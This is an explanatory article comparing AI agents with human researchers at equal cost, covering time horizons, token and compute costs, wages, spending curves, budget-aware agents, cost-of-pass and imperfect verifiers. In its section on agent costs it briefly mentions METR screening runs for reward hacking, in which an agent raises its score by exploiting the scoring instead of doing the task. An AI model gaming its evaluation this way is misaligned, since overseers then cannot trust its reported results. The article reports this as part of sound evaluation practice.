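# Comparing AI agents and human researchers at equal cost

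## Why compare at equal cost, and what counts as a cost

An AI agent is a language model that runs in a loop with tools, so that it can write code, run experiments and act on the results. Since about 2024, several groups have given agents and human experts the same problems in software and machine-learning research and compared their results. Such a comparison has to give both sides either the same number of hours or the same budget, in dollars or some other measure of resources. The choice can reverse the result, because an agent's attempt is cheap and easy to repeat, while an hour of a researcher's time is expensive.

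### How an agent works, and why the clock misleads

The harness is the software around the model that supplies tools, instructions, memory and a budget. Suppose the task is to make a training program run faster. The model reads the instructions and the existing code and writes a command. The harness executes the command, adds the output to a transcript and passes the transcript back to the model, which writes the next command. A research run is a long series of such steps, in which the model edits the code, starts experiments, reads the scores and keeps or drops each change. The run ends when the model submits an answer or the budget runs out.

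Agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete, according to *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, a page that the evaluation organisation METR updates as new models appear. Agents take fewer actions, often write a program in one go and look fewer things up. They also run in parallel. METR launches six independent runs of every task in its suite, about 1,000 runs in all, and estimates that these would take roughly a day if nothing broke. "Eight hours each" therefore means one working day for a person, but for agents it can mean anything from a single run to hundreds in parallel. An agent that finishes in forty minutes gains nothing from the rest of its eight hours unless someone restarts it, and whether to restart it depends on the budget.

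The sums involved can be small. Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks*, priced the human expert at $143.61 an hour and found that more than 80% of successful agent runs cost less than a tenth of what the person would have cost. They concluded that there was substantial room to spend more on running the models while staying competitive with people. An equal-time comparison leaves that room unused. (The models dated from early 2025 or before, and the figure covers successful runs only, a restriction that matters below.)

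The best-known measure of agents against people, the time horizon, also has hours as its unit, and readers often take it for the length of time an agent can work alone. It is the length of task, measured by how long it takes a human expert, that an agent completes with a stated probability, usually 50%. Kwa and colleagues timed people on tasks that ranged from seconds to many hours, ran agents on the same tasks, and fitted to each agent the curve

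p = σ(β · (log h − log t))

Here p is the agent's probability of success, and t is the geometric mean of the times people took when they succeeded at the task. The logistic function σ turns any number into a probability, and β sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. The horizon h is the value of t at which the bracket is zero and p is therefore one half. METR estimates that GPT-5, a model OpenAI released in 2025, has a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes.

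The formula includes neither the agent's running time nor its spending. The testers set token limits high enough for the success rate to level off. METR (2026), in a July note on metrics of model ability, describes this as roughly the same as reporting the score at a high level of spending, and adds that the result is not well defined if the score never levels off. Ord (2025) asked for the cost data for *Are the Costs of AI Agents Also Rising Exponentially?* and learned that some models had received barely enough budget to reach their plateau and others many times more. Two agents with the same horizon may therefore have spent very different amounts, and neither amount has a fixed relation to the human's pay.

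How much this matters depends on where the agent stalls. METR, in a 2026 note that proposes a measure with the budget built in, considers the omission minor while agents stop improving well below human cost, and important once they still make progress at comparable spending. (The proposed measure is the expenditure horizon, the largest budget at which an agent still does at least as well as a person given the same money.)

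### What the agent costs

Inference cost, the cost of running the model, is the visible part of the bill. Providers charge by the token, which is roughly a short word or a piece of a longer one, with separate prices for input tokens, which the model reads, and output tokens, which it writes. Output tokens cost more because, as the investment research firm PitchBook (2026) explains, a model generates them one after another and each one ties up scarce high-speed memory, whereas reading is cheap.

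The cost of reading still adds up in an agent's loop, because the model rereads the whole transcript at every step. If each step adds 2,000 tokens, the transcript holds 200,000 tokens after 100 steps, but the model has read 2,000 × (1 + 2 + … + 100), or about 10 million. Providers reduce this cost by storing the processed form of text the model has already read and charging a lower rate for these cached tokens. An estimate that prices all input at the full rate can therefore be much too high, while counting only the final transcript would underestimate the input in this example by a factor of about fifty.

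The cost of a success should also include failed runs. If one attempt in four succeeds, a buyer who wants a success should expect to pay for four attempts. This expected cost, called the cost-of-pass, is the cost of an attempt divided by its probability of success. The finding that most runs cost less than a tenth of human pay leaves out the failures, so it applies only to a buyer who knew in advance which runs would succeed.

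Another cost is experiment compute, the processor time used by the experiments an agent runs, which can cost far more than the tokens. METR set agents to work on the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model to a fixed quality in the least time, and experiments made up around 70–90% of the cost of most runs. This was partly because the harness gave each agent continuous access to 32 processors, and METR expects that a better harness would cost much less. The published spending curves for RE-Bench, a set of machine-learning research tasks that take an expert about eight hours each, leave out experiment compute.

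Two further costs are human labour. The first is building and tuning the harness. Kwa and colleagues spent around two to three engineer-weeks on each of the two models that received most attention, or $11,500 to $17,000 per model at their own wage. Spread over a thousand runs, that adds about a dozen dollars per run, but for a single project it may exceed all the other costs combined. The second is checking the results. METR screens its runs for reward hacking, in which an agent raises its score by exploiting the scoring instead of doing the task, and several reviewers look at each flagged run. For the speedrun, METR reran every claimed improvement more than 40 times and asked the contest's maintainer which ones were worth keeping.

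### What the researcher costs

Employers pay more than a researcher's salary, since they also cover benefits, payroll taxes, office space and management. Human researchers use compute for experiments too, though they may not use much. Two prolific speedrun contributors told METR that they had each spent $3,000 to $4,000 on processors across a combined 25 records, or $240 to $320 per record. They reported working 24 hours per record, which comes to $3,600 of labour at $150 an hour. METR counted processor time for the agents but not for the people. This omission biases the comparison against the agents by understating the human cost. The effect is less than a tenth here, but it would be much larger on a problem where every experiment is a large training run.

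Time spent on dead ends is harder to count, because it doesn't show in the finished code. Most of the contributors' time went into ideas that failed. One record took about 25 hours, including 20 of exploration that mostly led nowhere. For another, the contributor tried about 30 ideas over three days and found one that worked. METR had a language model estimate the effort behind each record from the code and the surrounding discussion. For a record whose contributor reported 40 hours of reading and experimenting, the estimate was around seven. Across six records, the estimates were about 37% too low. Time-horizon data have a related gap. The human length of a task comes from successful attempts, and only 286 of the 558 human attempts that Kwa and colleagues used for the longer tasks succeeded. Failures are left out on both sides, and there is no reason to expect the two omissions to cancel.

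Earlier work by other people is the hardest item to count. Three of those six speedrun records drew on published research, but the count leaves out the hours spent on that research. METR roughly estimates that a borrowed change takes about two hours of work for each 1% gain in speed, and an original one about eight times as long. Background thinking is similarly hard to count. One contributor estimated that he spent about 500 hours on it over a year. Spread over his 18 records, that adds about 28 hours to each, more than the average time spent on direct work.

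Agents also benefit from a great deal of earlier work. A model is trained on the published literature, and the provider recovers the expense of training, if at all, through token prices spread over all its customers. An agent that starts from a program people have spent two years improving also gets their labour for free. Comparisons usually leave earlier work out of both sides' costs. This is defensible when both sides can draw on the same papers, but it favours whichever side relies more on earlier work.

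### Dollars, tokens and processor hours

Once the costs are listed, they need a common unit. Dollars suit a buyer choosing between an agent and a person because they are the only usual unit in which wages, tokens and processor time can be added together. METR prefers dollars for this reason and includes the cost of experiments. *AI Agents That Matter* similarly argues that evaluations for people choosing a system to use should measure dollars rather than proxies such as the number of parameters (the adjustable values inside a model).

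The drawback of comparing costs in dollars is that prices change, so a comparison needs to state the date of its prices. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, said in its stock-market filing that Claude Opus 5.5 cut customers' cost per task by 40% compared with Opus 5 (Rijo, 2026, *Claude Opus 5.5 cuts cost per task 40%, Anthropic IPO filing says*). A saving of that size would reduce an agent's cost from 50% of a person's to 30%, even if the person's cost stayed the same.

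Token counts don't change when a provider changes its prices, which makes them convenient for comparing models with one another, or one model under two harnesses. Prices can distort such comparisons. Ord describes a chart of time horizon against dollars that made OpenAI's reasoning models look much more expensive than their rivals, apparently because the prices for some of them were estimates based on an older model. The gap was smaller in a later chart that used token counts. Tokens are still an imperfect measure, since models divide text differently and a token from a large model takes more computing than one from a small model. More seriously, human researchers have no token count. Counting the words they type would leave out their thinking, and the only way to convert an hour of thought into tokens is through its price, which means using dollars again.

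A laboratory that has money but is short of chips may care most about processor hours. Running the model and running its experiments use the same chips, so the laboratory wants to know what each processor hour yields. A person's own work uses almost no processor hours. The speedrun contributors worked mostly on a single processor, and one of them told METR that the bottleneck was ideas, not compute. An agent needs chips both to produce ideas and to test them. Such a laboratory could sensibly give a problem to its researchers even if the agent does better per dollar. However, processor hours leave out wages, and they mean little unless the type of chip is stated.

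### List price, serving cost and opportunity cost

Even in dollars, a single run can have several costs. An outside customer pays the list price, while the provider pays what it costs to serve the model. Serving the same run costs less on a busy machine than on a half-empty one, because providers group many customers' requests together and read the model from memory once for the whole group. PitchBook points out that a low price may therefore reflect either efficiency or a subsidy, and that nobody can tell which from a price sheet.

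Company accounts give only a loose bound on the compute cost of serving customers. Sacra, another investment research firm, puts Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter of 2026 at 1.72 times its compute and infrastructure expense, down from 2.08 times in the second. That expense includes more than serving customers, so the ratio is not a profit margin, but it implies that serving took at most about 58 cents of compute per dollar of third-quarter revenue, averaged over all customers.

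A laboratory that runs agents on its own chips faces another kind of cost, the value of whatever else those chips could have done. In a hypothetical example, a run uses chips that cost the laboratory $40 to operate, and customers would pay $100 for the same tokens. If the chips would otherwise have sat idle overnight, the run costs little more than the electricity. If customers are waiting, it costs $100 in lost sales. If it displaces a training experiment that the laboratory values at $250, it costs $250. Anthropic has faced this kind of scarcity and, according to Sacra, attributed most of its third-quarter fall in margin to $5 billion of higher-cost short-term compute. Comparisons at list prices are useful to outside buyers, but a laboratory that relies on them could estimate its own cost as several times too high or too low.

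### The choice of wage

The human cost depends mostly on the hourly rate. Ord reads a rate of $120 for a software engineer off a chart of human and agent costs. Kwa and colleagues use $143.61, the average salary of an L4 engineer at Google divided by 2,000 hours. METR uses $150, based on a salary of $300,000 that it considers reasonable starting pay for a junior AI researcher.

Leading laboratories pay far more. Anthropic spent $1.7 billion on employee compensation in the third quarter of 2026, or $106,920 per employee per month (Kabir, 2026, *Anthropic’s employee bill hit $1.7 billion in one quarter*). The headcount of about 5,300 in EconoTimes' *Anthropic’s IPO Price Values Employee Equity Pool at $232.5 Billion* (2026) fits that average. At 2,000 hours a year, the average comes to about $640 an hour, more than four times the highest of the published rates, but it covers all staff and is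 only a rough guide to what a researcher there earns. OpenAI is in the same range, with stock awards alone averaging $1.5 million per employee in 2025 (Fore, 2026, *OpenAI is paying workers $1.5 million in stock-based compensation on average*). Across the whole profession, the research group Epoch AI estimates annual pay from around $50,000 for a postdoctoral researcher to over $30 million for a few stars, or about $25 to $15,000 an hour.

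The sensible rule, which METR adopts in principle, is to price labor at the wage of the people who would ordinarily work on the problem. The resulting cost depends on which employer's wages a reader uses. METR estimates that a 1% improvement in the speedrun takes about 16 hours of work, which costs $2,400 at $150 an hour and about $10,300 at Anthropic's average wage.

An invented task shows what the wage does to the cost ratio, the agent's cost divided by the human cost for the same task. A researcher needs ten hours and $300 of experiments. An agent needs three attempts, each with $60 of tokens and $140 of experiments, and a researcher then spends an hour checking the result. With a wage of w dollars an hour, the ratio is

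(600 + w) / (300 + 10w)

At $150 an hour, the ratio is 750/1,800, or 0.42. At $640, it is 1,240/6,700, or 0.19. The wage is more than four times as high, but the ratio only falls by a little more than half, because the person who checks the agent's work earns more too. The ratio cannot fall below one tenth at any wage, because the checking takes one hour and the researcher's work takes ten. A hasty calculation that compared only the token cost of the one successful attempt with the researcher's pay at $150 an hour would have given 60/1,500, or 0.04.

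The hours and the wage also have to come from the same person. When Kwa and colleagues tested people on real issues from their organisation's own code, outside contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the staff who maintained it. Even the low end of that range is larger than the ratio between the $640 and $150 wages. Multiplying a frontier laboratory's pay by a contractor's hours therefore makes human work look far more expensive than it is. If the $640 researcher in the invented task finished in three hours instead of ten, the ratio would be 0.56, higher than it was at the lower wage.

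For many tasks, none of this changes the result of the comparison. Cunningham (2026), in *Expenditure on Agents*, finds that for most tasks, agents either do the work more cheaply than people or can't do it at all. Where an agent costs a thirtieth as much as a person, no plausible wage would make the person cheaper. The wage matters on open-ended problems, where further spending keeps improving the score and the costs of using agents and people are close.

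## Measures built from spending curves

On an open-ended problem, an agent's or a researcher's score depends on how much they spend, and a spending curve gives the score for each sum. Let s_A(x) be the agent's score after spending x dollars and s_H(x) the human's, where x includes the cost of experiments as well as tokens or wages. The inverse s_A⁻¹(q) is the smallest sum with which the agent reaches a score of q, and s_H⁻¹(q) is the same for the human.

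In an invented example, an agent and a researcher work on the same problem at three budgets, and higher scores are better.

| Budget | Agent's score | Researcher's score |
|---|---|---|
| $100 | 20 | 5 |
| $1,000 | 30 | 20 |
| $10,000 | 33 | 45 |

Testers can compute seven measures if they assume that each score follows a straight line between these budgets when spending is on a logarithmic scale, so that going from $1,000 to $2,000 adds as many points as going from $2,000 to $4,000. For some of the measures, they must first choose a budget b or a target score q.

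| Measure | Formula | Result in the example |
|---|---|---|
| Score at fixed spending | s_A(b), set against s_H(b) | Agent ahead 20 to 5 at $100, behind 33 to 45 at $10,000 |
| Score at plateau | s_A(b), with b large enough for the curve to be nearly flat | 30, or no plateau, depending on the meaning of "nearly" |
| Spending at fixed score | s_A⁻¹(q) | $100 for a score of 20, no value for 45 |
| Human-equivalent spending | s_H⁻¹(s_A(b)) | $1,000 for an agent with $100, about $3,300 for an agent with $10,000 |
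| Expenditure horizon | sup{x ≥ 0 : s_A(x) ≥ s_H(x)} | About $2,850 |
| Largest saving relative to a human | max over x of s_H⁻¹(s_A(x)) − x | About $1,500 |
| Human-relative cost at fixed score | s_H⁻¹(q) / s_A⁻¹(q) | 10 for a score of 20, about a third for 33 |

A vendor could truthfully advertise that an agent scores four times as high as a researcher, or that it does a researcher's work for a tenth of the price. A sceptic could truthfully reply that the researcher overtakes the agent at a budget below $3,000, and that the agent doesn't reach a score of 45 at any budget tested.

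### Fixed budgets and fixed targets

Most benchmark results are scores at fixed spending. They are adequate if the agent's curve flattens early, since any budget past that point gives about the same score. If the curve keeps climbing, the result can depend on the budget chosen, as it does in the example.

The agent's fourfold lead at $100 is also less informative than it sounds. Hansen, Auger and colleagues (2016) argue in *COCO*, a guide to comparing optimisation programs, that a ratio of scores at a fixed budget generally has no meaning, because nobody knows in advance how much harder it is to double a score. If the organisers of the invented problem squared every score, the agent's lead at $100 would go from fourfold to sixteenfold without any improvement in the work. The ratio of the costs of reaching a given result would stay the same, since the agent would still match the researcher's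 $1,000 result for $100.

Reporting the score at the plateau avoids an arbitrary budget, but it requires a rule for when a curve counts as flat. McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026), in *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, estimate the slope at the end of a curve from the last doubling of the budget:

g = (y(B) − y(B/2)) / log₁₀ 2

Here y is the success rate and B is the largest budget tested, so g is the gain in success rate per tenfold increase in spending. They describe growth as weak if g is below one percentage point. The invented agent is still gaining 3 points per tenfold increase at $10,000, so by this rule it has no plateau, and its 33% is only a lower bound on the success rate it could reach. A tester who set the threshold at 5 points would report a plateau of 30%, reached at $1,000.

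Spending at a fixed score is useful for studying how fast a given ability is getting cheaper, but it doesn't work when the agent never reaches that score. In that case, Hansen and colleagues suggest running the agent for longer or comparing final scores, though final scores can only rank the contestants. For agents that sometimes succeed, they also simulate restarts and add up the cost of all the failures before a success, much like cost-of-pass. This method gives no answer if every run failed.

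Missing values of this kind may be common for agents. Cunningham argues that agents have a lower elasticity than people at every level of spending, where elasticity is the percentage gain in score from spending 1% more. In the example, the agent's average elasticity is 0.18 between $100 and $1,000 and 0.04 between $1,000 and $10,000. The researcher's is 0.60 and 0.35 over the same ranges. On a curve as flat as the agent's, a small change in the target changes the cost a lot. Raising the target from 30 to 33 multiplies the agent's cost by ten and the researcher's by about 1.3. Cunningham also suggests that agents may have a lower ceiling than people, but this is harder to test because it concerns scores at enormous budgets.

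### Measuring the agent against the human curve

Human-equivalent spending is what a person would have to spend to match the agent's result. The agent's $1,000 result would cost the researcher about $2,500, and its $10,000 result about $3,300. The time horizon is a related but coarser measure, since it records only whether the agent passed or failed and combines many tasks. Keeping the actual score gets more information from each run, but the tester then has to pay people to work at several budgets to produce a full human curve.

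The expenditure horizon marks the last budget at which the agent keeps up with the researcher. (The supremum in the formula is simply that budget if the curves are continuous.) In the example, the two scores are equal when

30 + 3u = 20 + 25u

where u is the number of tenfold increases above $1,000. This gives u = 10/22, or about 0.45, and a horizon of $1,000 × 10^(10/22), or about $2,850. Cunningham and Shetty (2026), in *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D*, explain such a crossing by supposing that agents can pick only the low-hanging fruit.

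The horizon combines both curves in one number, and rescaling the scores does not change where the true curves cross. However, the estimate can be no more accurate than the curves. The data from three budgets show only that the crossing lies between $1,000 and $10,000, and any more precise figure depends on interpolation. Straight lines on an ordinary dollar scale would put it near $5,100.

The horizon is also unstable when the curves have similar slopes. A two-point error in the researcher's scores would move the $2,850 estimate only to about $2,300 or $3,500. But suppose the agent's score rose from 30 to 50 between $1,000 and $10,000, instead of from 30 to 33. If both lines continued, they would meet at $100,000, and the same error would move that estimate to about $40,000 or $250,000. The formula also uses only the last crossing, so an agent that fell behind at $300 and caught up at $2,000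 would get no penalty for the gap.

The saving is zero at the horizon, because the agent and the researcher reach the same score for the same money, so a long horizon doesn't imply a large saving. The saving is largest earlier, rising from $900 when the agent has spent $100 to about $1,500 at $1,000, then shrinking as the agent's curve flattens. A buyer who wanted a score of 45 could therefore spend $1,000 on the agent and then pay the researcher to continue from 30, for a total of about $8,500 instead of $10,000. This assumes that the researcher can continue from the agent's solution as easily as from their own, which may be optimistic if the agent's code is hard to follow.

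Human-relative cost at a fixed score is the inverse of the cost ratio, so larger values favour the agent. In the example, it falls from 10 at a score of 20 to 2.5 at 30 and 0.33 at 33, so the figure means little without the target score. If agents did everything people do at a tenth of the price, it would be 10 at every target, and one number would describe the whole comparison.

These measures alone can't determine whom to hire, because the choice also depends on what a point is worth. Suppose a buyer must choose either the agent or the researcher, at one of the three budgets. If a point is worth $50, the best choice is the agent at $100, with a net value of $900. If a point is worth $1,000, the best choice is the researcher at $10,000, with a net value of $35,000, compared with $29,000 for the agent at $1,000.

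### When agents lead at every budget

Several of these measures depend on the researcher eventually outscoring the agent. Suppose a later agent scores 25, 40 and 50 at the three budgets, while the researcher's scores stay the same. The tester can then report only that the expenditure horizon exceeds $10,000, the largest budget tested. Human-equivalent spending can't be calculated for the agent's $10,000 result, because the researcher never reached 50.

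The largest saving becomes hard to interpret. It is about $5,300 at a score of 40 and $6,800 at a score of 45, and it is still rising where the human data end. A tester who had paid people to go on for longer would have found a larger one. Human-relative cost still works for any target that people do reach, and comes to 6.3 for a score of 40 and 3.2 for 45. Beyond 45 only the measures that need no human curve are left. These can rank agents against one another, but they no longer relate an agent's work to a person's. (METR's own testers are finding measurement harder too: Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, add in the full title that these capabilities are "getting harder to measure".)

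### One long run or several planned ones

A tester can trace an agent's curve by starting a single $10,000 run and recording the best score so far when spending passes $100 and $1,000. Alternatively, the tester can start a separate run for each budget and tell the agent how much it has. Three separate runs would cost $11,100 in total, and a detailed curve would cost far more, while the single run costs $10,000 however many points are recorded.

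A spending curve read from one long run can differ from a curve built from separate runs with different budgets. An agent that expects to spend $10,000 might use the first $1,000 to read the code and build testing tools, and have no results yet. With a budget of $1,000, the same agent might start with quick fixes. A person would also plan a day's work differently from a week's. The curves agree only if each step depends on what has happened so far and not on how much money is left.

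Computer scientists have long drawn this distinction for ordinary programs. *Contract Scheduling With Predictions* (2020) describes contract algorithms, which are given their running time in advance and may have nothing useful if stopped early, and interruptible algorithms, which must always have an answer ready. Running a contract algorithm repeatedly, with time limits of 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on, makes it interruptible. If the interruption comes just before the run of length 8 ends, the program has used almost 15 units of time, but its longest finished run had only 4. The worst-case ratio between these two times approaches 4 as the runs get longer, and no other schedule has a better worst case. When the budget isn't known in advance, a program may therefore need up to four times as long to match a single run with a known time limit.

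The benefit of planning for a known budget varies with the budget's size. *Multiple-Goal Heuristic Search* (2011) compared a search program that knew its resource limit with the same program's results partway through one continuous run. At 10% of the full resources, the program that knew its limit did 1.4 times as well on average. At 5%, it did 7.6 times as well, or 2.8 times without two extreme cases. If AI agents behaved similarly, a curve from one long run would understate their performance most at small budgets, where they usually do best against people.

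Language-model agents perform modestly better when they are told their budget. In *Budget-Aware Tool Use Enables Effective Agent Scaling*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025) limited how many times web-search agents could call each tool. A Gemini 2.5 Pro agent that wasn't told its limit made an average of 13.8 searches per question with a limit of 30, and 14.2 with a limit of 100. It often stopped because it concluded that its answer was good enough or that it was stuck. Its accuracy on BrowseComp, a set of questions whose answers are hard to find online, was 12.6% with the limit of 100. When a tracker displayed the remaining budget at every step, the agent reached 12.8% with only 10 calls per tool, at about two thirds of the cost, and 14.6% with 100.

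Differences of two points are not much larger than the variation between repeated runs, but accuracy rose for all three models on all three main benchmarks. The tracker also included a short guide to using tools at different budget levels, which may explain part of the gain.

An agent that knows its budget may still plan poorly for it. In *BAGEN*, Lin, Wang and colleagues (2026) recorded five models on four kinds of task, from box-pushing puzzles to software repair. They replayed each run and asked the model at every step how much more it would need to spend, or whether the task had become impossible. In all 20 combinations of model and task, the models underestimated the remaining spending more often than they overestimated it. In failed runs, more than 70% of the models' answers still rated success as feasible after 60% of the budget was gone. Stopping whenever the model predicted failure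 would have saved 28–64% of the tokens in failed runs, but lowered the success rate by 1.6 to 4.2 percentage points.

An equal-cost comparison should give the researchers and the agent the same information. If the researchers know they have eight hours, but the agent's score comes from the early part of a much longer run, only the researchers could plan for the deadline.

### Agents' curves at large token budgets

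The largest controlled study of agents' spending curves has no matching curves for humans, and it measures spending in tokens. McFadyen and colleagues, most of whom work at the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), tested six Anthropic and OpenAI models released between May 2025 and March 2026 on five benchmarks. They added earlier AISI data on two sets of hacking tasks, for a total of 12 models. On the five main benchmarks, every model used the same simple harness and was allowed between 5 and 30 million tokens per run, including input.

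When the transcript grew too long, the harness replaced old parts of it with summaries. The harness allowed up to 999 submissions per run. The agent learned whether each submission was correct in one condition, and only that the harness had saved its answer in the other. Each model made five attempts at every task in each condition.

For comparison, the researchers worked out how many tokens published evaluations of the same benchmarks usually allow. The gains from exceeding that number, averaged over models and both conditions, varied widely between benchmarks.

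| Benchmark | Usual upper limit (tokens) | Limit in the study | Gain (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert questions) | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 |
| FrontierMath (advanced mathematics) | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 |
| TerminalBench (command-line tasks) | 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 |
| SWE-Bench Pro (software repair) | 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 |
| HealthBench (medical advice) | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 |

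The spread around each of the two large averages is almost as large as the average itself, and the FrontierMath figure is based on only 12 problems. The small gains have different explanations. Evaluations of the two software benchmarks often already allow many tokens, whereas HealthBench scores barely changed even with over 600 times the usual budget.

AISI's summary of this work, *More compute, more capability*, puts the gain on the software benchmarks at about 25% because it measures the gain from 1 million tokens instead of the top of the usual range. On TerminalBench, all six models were still improving by more than a point per tenfold increase when they reached the limit.

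The curves count a run as a success if any of its submissions was correct, even when the agent could not tell which one. Counting only the first or last submission lowered success rates on most benchmarks. The curves are therefore more relevant to a buyer who can recognise a correct answer, as with code that has good tests, than to one who must rely on the agent's final choice.

Spending curves also depend on how the agent divides its budget. McFadyen and colleagues compared one long run with ten shorter ones at the same total cost, and counted a task as solved if any of the ten succeeded. At the full budget, splitting the budget raised the average on Humanity's Last Exam from 42% to 61%, but on FrontierMath only from 62.5% to 65.3%. Three of the four newest models did worse on FrontierMath with ten short runs than with one long one.

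To find out how newer models improve, the researchers separated three components. Reach is the share of tasks a model solves in at least two runs, efficiency is the number of output tokens it needs for those tasks, and reliability is how often it solves them. Reach improved on all six benchmarks in this analysis, but by different amounts. On AISI's capture-the-flag hacking tasks, the estimated chance that a task of average difficulty was within reach was 49 percentage points higher for the newest model than for the oldest. The difference was 25 points on TerminalBench and only 3.5 points on SWE-Bench Pro. Reliability improved on every benchmark except HealthBench.

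Efficiency improved on four of the six benchmarks. The newest model needed about a quarter as many output tokens as the oldest on the hacking tasks, two thirds as many on TerminalBench and four fifths as many on SWE-Bench Pro. FrontierMath and Humanity's Last Exam showed no clear change. Newer models solve harder tasks, which may need more tokens, so the researchers repeated the analysis on tasks that every model could solve. The overall pattern was similar, though the hacking figure rose from about 25% to about 40%.

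These results affect the choice of measure because newer models have improved mostly in which tasks they can do and how reliably they do them. Their curves therefore rise at the high-spending end as well as shifting left. Measuring the spending needed for a score that older models could already reach misses that rise, and so does measuring the score at a small fixed budget. Spending at a fixed score would capture all the progress if newer models differed only in using fewer tokens for the same work.

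The token budget can also change how fast AI agents appear to improve. AISI estimated a time horizon for its hacking tasks at a success rate of 80% instead of the usual 50%. For the most capable models, raising the budget from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens per task lengthened this horizon from about 2 hours to about 14. Across the past year's models, the upward trend was about 60% steeper at the larger budget. A low limit affects long tasks first, because the minimum number of tokens any agent needed to solve a task grew roughly in proportion to the time a skilled person would need. AISI found this on its own tasks and on METR's software tasks, with considerable variation around the trend. One simulated attack on a company network would take an expert about 20 hours, and no model completed it with a budget below 30 million tokens.

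Published evaluations seldom include enough detail to correct for any of this. McFadyen and colleagues reviewed 61 sources for the seven benchmarks, including research papers, developers' reports on their own models and public leaderboards. Of these, 42 gave no token budget, 47 no time limit and 57 no cost limit. If a source gives no budget, readers cannot place its scores on the agent's spending curve or work out what a person could have done for the same money.

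## What repeated cheap attempts can buy

The simplest way to spend more money on an agent is to run it again. If the buyer has a test for correct answers, they can keep paying for attempts until one passes, and a cheap agent that usually fails may still cost less than a person. That depends on why the attempts fail and how much it costs to check them.

### The cost of one success

Suppose that an attempt costs C dollars and succeeds with probability p, whatever happened on earlier attempts. For the first success to come on attempt n, there must be n − 1 failures and then a success, which has probability (1 − p)^(n−1) · p. The expected number of attempts is therefore

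p + 2(1 − p)p + 3(1 − p)²p + … = 1/p

so the cost-of-pass is C/p. Erol, El and colleagues (2025), in *Cost-of-Pass*, introduced this measure, which is infinite for a problem the model never solves.

If each attempt costs C dollars to run and V dollars to check, and succeeds with probability p, the expected cost per success is (C + V)/p. An agent that costs $2 per attempt and succeeds one time in ten therefore costs $20 per success on average if an automatic test checks its work for free. If an engineer on $150 an hour spends 12 minutes checking each attempt, the average rises to $320. In that case, halving the agent's price would save only $10 per success, while doubling its success rate would save $160.

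To compare models with people, Erol and colleagues define a frontier cost-of-pass. For each problem, they take the lower of the best model's cost-of-pass and an expert's fee, then average over the problems. They assume that a qualified expert always succeeds, so the frontier is finite even where every model fails. Between May 2024 and February 2025, the declining part of this cost halved about every 2.6 months on MATH-500, a set of competition math problems, and about every 7.1 months on a harder math exam.

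Almost all of that progress came from new models. Erol and colleagues also tried majority voting, in which a model answers the same question three or four times and the most common answer is used. Voting didn't lower the frontier on any of their six sets of questions. Three votes cost three times as much as one answer, so voting would have to triple the chance of success to break even.

### Retrying a task the agent can't do

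In the formula C/p, p is the success rate on one particular task, but published benchmark scores are usually averages over many tasks. Suppose an agent has a 50% chance of passing each of half the tasks and no chance on the others. On average, it would pass 25% of the tasks on one try and about 50% within ten tries, because more tries don't help on tasks it has no chance of passing. Using 25% as the success rate for every task would give an estimate of 1 − 0.75^10, or 94%, within ten tries.

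The error in dollars can be just as large. Suppose an attempt costs $5, an expert costs $200, and testing is free and reliable. Dividing $5 by the 25% success rate gives an estimate of $20 per success. The frontier cost is $105, the average of $10 for the half of tasks the agent can do and $200 for the other half, but a buyer would have to know in advance which tasks the agent can do to pay that little. Without that knowledge, the best policy is to try the agent up to five times and hire the expert if every attempt fails, at an average cost of about $120 per task. This saves about $80 per task compared with always hiring the expert, less than half the $180 saving expected from the $20 estimate.

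Real tasks vary more smoothly in difficulty, but the results are similar. *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (Iyengar, 2026) describes a small Meta model, Llama-3-8B-Instruct, whose success rate on competition problems averages 27% per try. If all the problems were equally hard, ten tries would solve 96% of them. The measured success rates imply 61%, because the model almost never solves 44 of the 128 problems. Switching to a second model may not help much either. The success rates of Google's Gemma-7B on the same problems had a correlation of 0.80 with Llama's, so the two models tended to fail on the same ones.

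An older experiment shows how this affects the price of additional successes. In *Large Language Monkeys*, Brown, Juravsky and colleagues (2024) ran a cheap DeepSeek model up to 250 times on each of the 300 software bugs in SWE-bench Lite, and counted a bug as solved if any attempt passed the benchmark's tests. The costs below use their price of 0.72 cents per attempt and assume that every bug gets its full number of attempts.

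| Attempts per bug | Forecast if all bugs were equally hard | Bugs solved | Cost of each additional bug solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 15.9% | 15.9% | $0.05 |
| 5 | 58% | 29.6% | $0.21 |
| 250 | Almost 100% | 56% | $6.69 |

The cost of another success rose more than a hundredfold, whereas under the simple formula it would stay constant. Even so, $6.69 is less than the cost of three minutes of an engineer's time at $150 an hour. Five attempts with the DeepSeek model also solved more bugs than one attempt with GPT-4o, which solved 24%, at less than a third of the cost. Retrying can stay cheap long after the formula stops holding, provided there is a way to identify the successful attempt.

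### Choosing among the attempts

A developer with a new bug doesn't have the benchmark's hidden tests to show which attempt is correct. Brown and colleagues therefore separated coverage, the share of problems for which at least one attempt is correct, from the ability to find that attempt. On competition mathematics, going from 100 to 10,000 attempts raised the coverage of Llama-3-8B-Instruct from 82.9% to 98.4%. They then tried to select answers by majority vote, by a second model trained to score answers, and by both combined. A majority vote can't find a correct answer that appears once in a thousand attempts, and the success rate of the best method rose only from 40.5% to 41.4% with the same increase in attempts.

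Iyengar derives how an imperfect verifier limits the result. Suppose that an attempt is correct with probability p, and that the verifier accepts a correct answer with probability τ and a wrong one with probability f. Then a = τp is the chance that an attempt is correct and accepted, and s = τp + f(1 − p) is the chance that it is accepted at all. If the buyer pays for N attempts and picks at random among those the verifier accepts, the chance of a correct answer is

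(a/s) · (1 − (1 − s)^N)

More attempts bring the second factor closer to 1, since the verifier eventually accepts something. The first factor, the share of accepted answers that are correct, stays the same, so it sets a ceiling on the success rate. If a verifier accepts 90% of correct answers and 10% of wrong ones, the ceiling is 50% when one attempt in ten is correct, and ten attempts already reach 43%. When only one attempt in a hundred is correct, the ceiling is about 8%. A verifier that works well enough on easy tasks can therefore be nearly useless on hard ones, where a buyer would most want to retry.

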